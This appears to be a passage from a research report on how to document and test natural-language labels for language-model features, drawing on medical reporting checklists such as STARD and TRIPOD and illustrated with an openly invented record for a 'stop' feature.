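The results section breaks performance down by group and by condition, because an average can hide failures. Commercial face analysis systems, for example, had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for other groups. Similarly, the results for a label would report recall separately for strong and weak activations, or precision separately for prose and code.

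Model cards also list uses that are out of scope, an idea inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One of Mitchell and colleagues' examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". An explanation that nobody has tested on code could have a similar warning.

In practice, many developers leave out the warnings. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool to turn the pages of 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, into standard machine-readable records. Every record had the required fields, which identify the model, but only about 17% had anything on technical limitations and about 10% had a safety-risk assessment. The tool may have missed some limitations described in an unusual form, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern when it rated 100 model cards for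 completeness. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth.

Published test results also often omit basic settings needed to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one of these settings, such as the prompt template or the maximum output length.

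### What medicine requires of a test

A label works much like a diagnostic test. A blood test sorts patients into those who probably have a disease and those who probably don't, and researchers check the result against a better method, called the reference standard. A scorer uses a label to sort texts into those that should activate a feature and those that shouldn't, and the reference standard is the feature's real activation.

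Studies of diagnostic tests have a reporting standard called STARD. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 essential items, many of which have a direct equivalent for labels.

| STARD item | Equivalent for a label |
|---|---|
| How researchers found the participants, and whether the sample was random | Text source, passage length, and how researchers picked the passages |
| Severity of disease among people who have it | Activation strengths in the active passages |
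| Other diagnoses among people without the disease | How similar the inactive passages are to active ones |
| Cut-off for a positive result, and whether researchers set it in advance | Activation that counts as firing, and whether researchers set it in advance |
| Whether the people reading the test knew the reference result | Whether the scorer had access to the activations |
| Handling of unclear results | Handling of passages that match the label only partly |
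| Table of test results against reference results | Number of active and inactive passages that the scorer accepts and rejects |

Label studies contain some of the mistakes these items are meant to expose. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a study whose only controls are healthy people may not show how well a test works in a clinic, where many patients have some other illness. Using random inactive passages as controls has the same weakness. Another problem is leaving out unclear cases, as FADE's responsiveness score does with texts in which the concept is only partly present.

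The table of counts may be the most useful item, because it lets readers calculate precision for the rate at which they expect the feature to fire, whether that is one passage in 100 or one in 10,000. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's accuracy varies with the patients and the setting. A label's recall likewise depends on the kind of text.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the corresponding standard for models that estimate a patient's risk. Its 27-item checklist covers both traditional statistics and machine learning. It distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which researchers usually measure with AUROC. The evaluation data must not overlap with the training data and should represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A record could follow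 their example by stating which texts an explanation was "tested on" instead of calling it "validated".

A version of STARD for AI-based tests appeared in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, this version emphasizes matters such as where the data came from, how people annotated them, and whether anyone evaluated the system on outside data. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the extra items lengthen the checklist and could discourage people from using it.

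### Do checklists improve reporting?

Publishing a checklist helps a little. After the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, studies reported an average of 1.4 more items. Later, *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items and that only five mentioned following STARD.

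Asking authors to complete a checklist doesn't seem to help much more. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,689 manuscripts about animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For a random half, the journal asked authors to fill in a checklist showing where the manuscript covered each item. No accepted manuscript in either group complied fully. Reporting improved on only one of the checklist's 38 parts, the details of animal care, from 52% of manuscripts to 74%. The journal never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

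A completed checklist can also be wrong. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors*, compared 12 published clinical trial papers with their submitted checklists. Six papers came with the wrong version of the checklist. Of the other six, only one reported everything its checklist claimed. The researchers suspect that a completed checklist may give editors false reassurance.

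Checking the entries seems to work better. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 24 manuscripts into two groups. For one group, an expert compared the checklist with the manuscript and told the authors exactly what was missing. Those manuscripts averaged 7.0 of eight core items, compared with 5.7 in the other group. The check took 87 minutes per manuscript. The trial was small, took place at one journal, and used estimated scores for the six manuscripts that editors rejected.

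A mandatory checklist may also help. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared 80 animal studies in *Nature*, which had introduced a checklist, and *Cell*, which hadn't. Reporting of randomization, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much in *Nature* as in *Cell*. The comparison wasn't randomized, so other differences between the journals could explain part of the gap.

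Another idea is to give authors the checklist earlier, in a template they can write in. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, randomized 130 authors but received only 37 manuscripts. Authors with templates reported 57% of the items completely, compared with 50% for authors without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to 18 percentage points, so templates could have no benefit or help quite a lot.

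All of this evidence is about people writing papers. Software could fill in most of a label's record while it runs the test, but the lesson about checking probably still applies, especially to the fields that require judgement.

### Four proposals for explanations

Researchers have proposed several formats for documenting explanations or tests of them, but each includes only part of what a label's record needs.

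*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever provides an explanation should include a card stating which conclusions do and don't follow from it. In one example, a bank's automated system refuses a loan and suggests that the applicant increase their savings to 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice also holds for larger savings, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also warns that a new job or a change in the number of dependants could alter the decision. Without the card, the applicant could easily assume that the advice would still hold a year later.

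The loan card is so exact because the bank's model is a small decision tree with a limited number of inputs, which the provider can analyse directly. No one can draw a similar boundary around all the texts on which a label holds. A label therefore needs error rates and a confidence, which the loan card lacks. Günther and colleagues also argue that their cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. From December 2027, the Act will require some high-risk systems to be transparent enough for professional users to interpret their output. This requirement wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to document feature labels.

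*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) presents a card that documents the metric used to score an explanation, rather than the explanation itself. The card has a field for known failures and another for "gaming risk", meaning ways to get a high score without a better explanation. The paper includes a completed card for a metric that hides the parts of an image marked as important in an explanation and measures how far the model's confidence falls. An explanation could score well on this metric if it marks parts whose removal makes the image look unnatural.

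For detection scoring, the entry under gaming risk might read: "A label that is too broad can get a perfect score if the inactive texts are random." For fuzzing, the entry could mention Chen's rule, which scored well by counting marks. Each metric needs only one card, which every label's record can link to, but the card doesn't show whether a particular label is right.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, designed a card for explanations in medical devices. One part describes the method, its users and its limitations. The other reports four qualities:

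- **Consistency:** whether similar inputs get similar explanations.
- **Plausibility:** whether the explanation matches what an expert would expect.
- **Fidelity:** whether it matches how the model really works.
- **Usefulness:** whether it helps people do their task.

The researchers tried the first three on heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, though the model's accuracy stayed stable.

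CHIVE showed that a label can be true without helping anyone, so usefulness is a valuable addition. Plausibility needs more caution, because the expected answer can be wrong, and then a plausible label is more dangerous than an odd one. The card describes how a method performs in general, so it doesn't report confidence in individual explanations.

The closest proposal for labels is the checklist by van der Ben and colleagues, which grew out of their experiments on unstable scores. It has five fields:

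- the text collection, with its size and subject matter
- the number of activating examples and how researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

They also suggest that a score should pass only if, across repeated runs, its ICC (their measure of reliability) is at least 0.5 and the overlap between the top features is at least twice what chance would produce. None of their own four scores would pass across draws.

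The checklist only has fields for things the study measured, so it omits the scorer, the choice of inactive texts, known failures and confidence. It was designed to make papers comparable and does so with very little paperwork, but someone deciding whether to trust a single label needs more information than it records.

### What label databases publish now

Some labels on Neuronpedia have no scores. In May 2026, Neuronpedia explained that labels from the best models can be expensive and that scoring them costs even more. It also described many of the settings behind labels, including the prompt's wording and the choice of data for the explainer, as "vibes-based". A record should include these settings, since a different choice could have produced a different label.

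Neuronpedia has since added scores that take less compute, based on natural language autoencoders. In the two versions that work best, the autoencoder writes its own description of a feature, and the score measures how close that description is in meaning to the existing label. Neuronpedia says these versions work "okay" and calls one of them "extremely hacky". Neither version tests the label on any text, so an inaccurate label can still score well. The autoencoder may make the same mistake, or the label may be close in meaning to the correct one, as "the word stop" probably is for the "stop" feature. A record should therefore name the kind of score as well as its value.

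The site also publishes its labels, top activations and other data in bulk. Outsiders can use this data to check the results, as Chen did by recalculating stored fuzzing scores.

Transluce's database provides more evidence about individual labels. It can show several candidate labels for a neuron with their scores, so a reader can see which one scored best, but not the texts for which that label is wrong.

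AI companies sometimes qualify their evidence from model internals in the accompanying text. Anthropic's researchers, for example, warned that their figures for suspected tests weren't calibrated. Such a warning can be lost when someone copies a figure into a summary or chart. A field in the record labelled "calibrated: no" would be easier to keep with the figure.

### A complete record for the "stop" feature

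The record below combines the most useful parts of these formats. All the details and numbers are invented. This version of the feature also fires weakly on "can't stop" and doesn't fire on "don't stop" in titles, so that the label has some realistic errors.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
| Type of claim | When the feature fires |
| Unit | Feature 4021 of autoencoder v1.2, layer 12, Example-2B (March 2026 release) |
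| Explainer | Model A, shown the 10 strongest examples and 5 from each quartile |
| Scorer | Model B, with no access to activations |
| Test texts | 100,000 random 33-token passages of English web text, separate from the explainer's examples |
| Activation range | Everything above zero; the feature fired on 100 passages (0.1%) |
| Recall | 0.88 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.93): 88 of 100 active passages accepted |
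| Recall by strength | 25, 24, 23 and 16 of 25, from the strongest quartile to the weakest |
| Precision at the natural rate | 0.81 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.92): 6 of 30,000 random inactive passages accepted |
| Similar inactive passages | 0 of 50 accepted; all contain "stop" without a negative |
| Known failures | Misses "can't stop" (9 passages, all weak); wrongly includes song and film titles (5 passages) |
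| Unexplained errors | 3 active passages missed; 1 inactive passage accepted through a scorer error |
| Repeat draws | Same label in 4 of 5 draws, "stop" after "don't" in the other; ICC of the pipeline's scores 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.85 that precision and recall both exceed 0.7 on new English web text |
| Calibration | 102 of 120 labels with similar results met this standard in a second test |
| Not tested | Code, chat, other languages, longer passages, other versions of the model |
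| Does not follow | That the feature fires on "keep going", or that it affects the model's replies |
| Suitable use | Finding passages for a person to read; not suitable as an automatic alarm |
| Data | Links to the prompts, passages, activations and verdicts |

The precision applies to ordinary text, where the feature rarely fires. The scorer accepted 6 of 30,000 inactive passages, or 0.02%. At that rate, it would accept about 20 of the 99,900 inactive passages in the sample, along with the 88 active ones:

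$$\text{precision} = \frac{88}{88 + 20} \approx 0.81$$

The interval accounts for chance variation in the number of false acceptances but treats the recall as exact, so the real uncertainty is slightly greater.

The precision of 0.81 and the confidence of 0.85 are easy to confuse because the numbers are similar. The confidence is the chance that the label's precision meets the stated standard of 0.7, so someone who needs a precision of 0.9 can't use the confidence figure.

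The failures are specific enough that researchers searching for pleas to continue could add "can't stop" to the label and filter out titles. They would then have to test the revised label on new passages, because they wrote it to correct errors on the old ones.

Under repeat draws, the four matching labels out of five are evidence about this feature, but the ICC compares many features, so it describes the pipeline and would be the same in every record the pipeline produces.

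For a free-text reading, the middle section of the record should replace precision and recall with a list of claims. The list would give each claim's specificity, its support in the text and any experiment that tested it, as in the example of the Korean language notice.

### One line for each label

An interface that shows thousands of labels has no room for twenty fields. A one-line version can keep the ones that most affect a reader's decision and link to the rest:

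- "stop" after "don't" or "won't" · when it fires · web text · precision 0.81, recall 0.88 · misses "can't stop" · confidence 0.85
- plural nouns · when it fires · web text · detection 0.95 on a balanced test · precision unknown · confidence not calibrated
- coding syntax · **untested**

The first label had the full test, and the second had only a standard detection test. Nobody has tested the third, and the line includes that fact because a reader could take a blank space to mean the label has no problems. If even this line is too long, the interface could show just the label, its confidence and its most common failure. Bulk exports should contain the same fields, since many users and AI agents will never open the web page.

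### Cost across millions of units

The most obvious objection to testing each label is the amount of compute it requires. The test in the example takes around 5 million tokens per label, or 5 trillion for a dictionary of a million features.

Most of the record is the same for every label in the dictionary, so the pipeline can fill in the model version, explainer, text source, ICC and untested conditions once. Only the label's own results need new tests, and a random sample can provide a useful default for those.

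| Testing plan for a million labels | Input tokens |
|---|---|
| Full test of every label | 5 trillion |
| Detection on 100 passages for every label | 17 billion |
| Full test of 500 random labels | 2.5 billion |

Testing the sample of 500 takes about a seventh as many tokens as running the standard detection test on every label, and would estimate the share of labels that meet the standard to within about 4 percentage points. If 60% of the sample passed, the record for each remaining label could read, "Not tested individually; about 60% of labels from this pipeline meet the standard." As a default, this note is less misleading than a bare label, although it doesn't show which labels fail. Someone who wants to rely on a particular label can then run the full test on it.

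### Boxes filled in mechanically

Another objection is that people will fill in the record without thinking, as some authors did with medical checklists. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have not widely adopted documentation they have to enter by hand. Their system assembles its cards automatically from existing sources.

Language models can help draft this record, but they leave things out. *MetaGAI* (2026) tested models that draft documentation for other models and for datasets. One of them, Qwen3-30B, almost never invented anything but omitted 21% of the fields it should have filled in. Giving it more source material barely helped. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that a language model extract the factual entries and leave those that require judgement, including known failures, to the author.

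The record is easier to fill in for machine-generated labels, because the pipeline already has the details of the model, texts and settings it used. It can also list the passages that the label got wrong, so that a person or another model can look for a pattern in them. A field that requires actual passages is harder to fill with an empty phrase such as "may not work in all contexts".

Someone still has to check the records. Blanco and colleagues' expert needed 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, checking a million records would take about 725 years of full-time work, but checking a random 500 would take about 725 hours, which is feasible for a widely used database. Checking a label can also be more thorough than checking a clinical trial report, because anyone with access to the target model can rerun the test on the published passages, while an editor can't repeat the trial.

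### Readers who ignore uncertainty

A record is little use if readers look only at the label, and medical studies give some reason for concern. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading medical images did worse when the computer was deliberately set to mark the wrong places, and studies in which biased explanations made diagnoses less accurate. These results show that wrong explanations can mislead people, but not whether a stated confidence level would have protected them.

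More information can also slow readers down. In another study that Lago and colleagues describe, people took 140% longer to answer questions with a detailed kind of explanation. When the designers added interactive arrows pointing to similar images, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. How a record displays its fields could therefore matter as much as which fields it contains.

AI agents can be misled too, as Gemini was by feature labels in the CHIVE experiment. Those labels had no confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini would have used such scores sensibly.

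Software can enforce some caution so that it doesn't depend on the reader. A search page could hide untested labels unless the user asks for them, and a tool for agents could return "no reliable label" when a label's confidence is below a chosen threshold. That threshold would hide many correct labels, as the agreement filter for activation oracles does.
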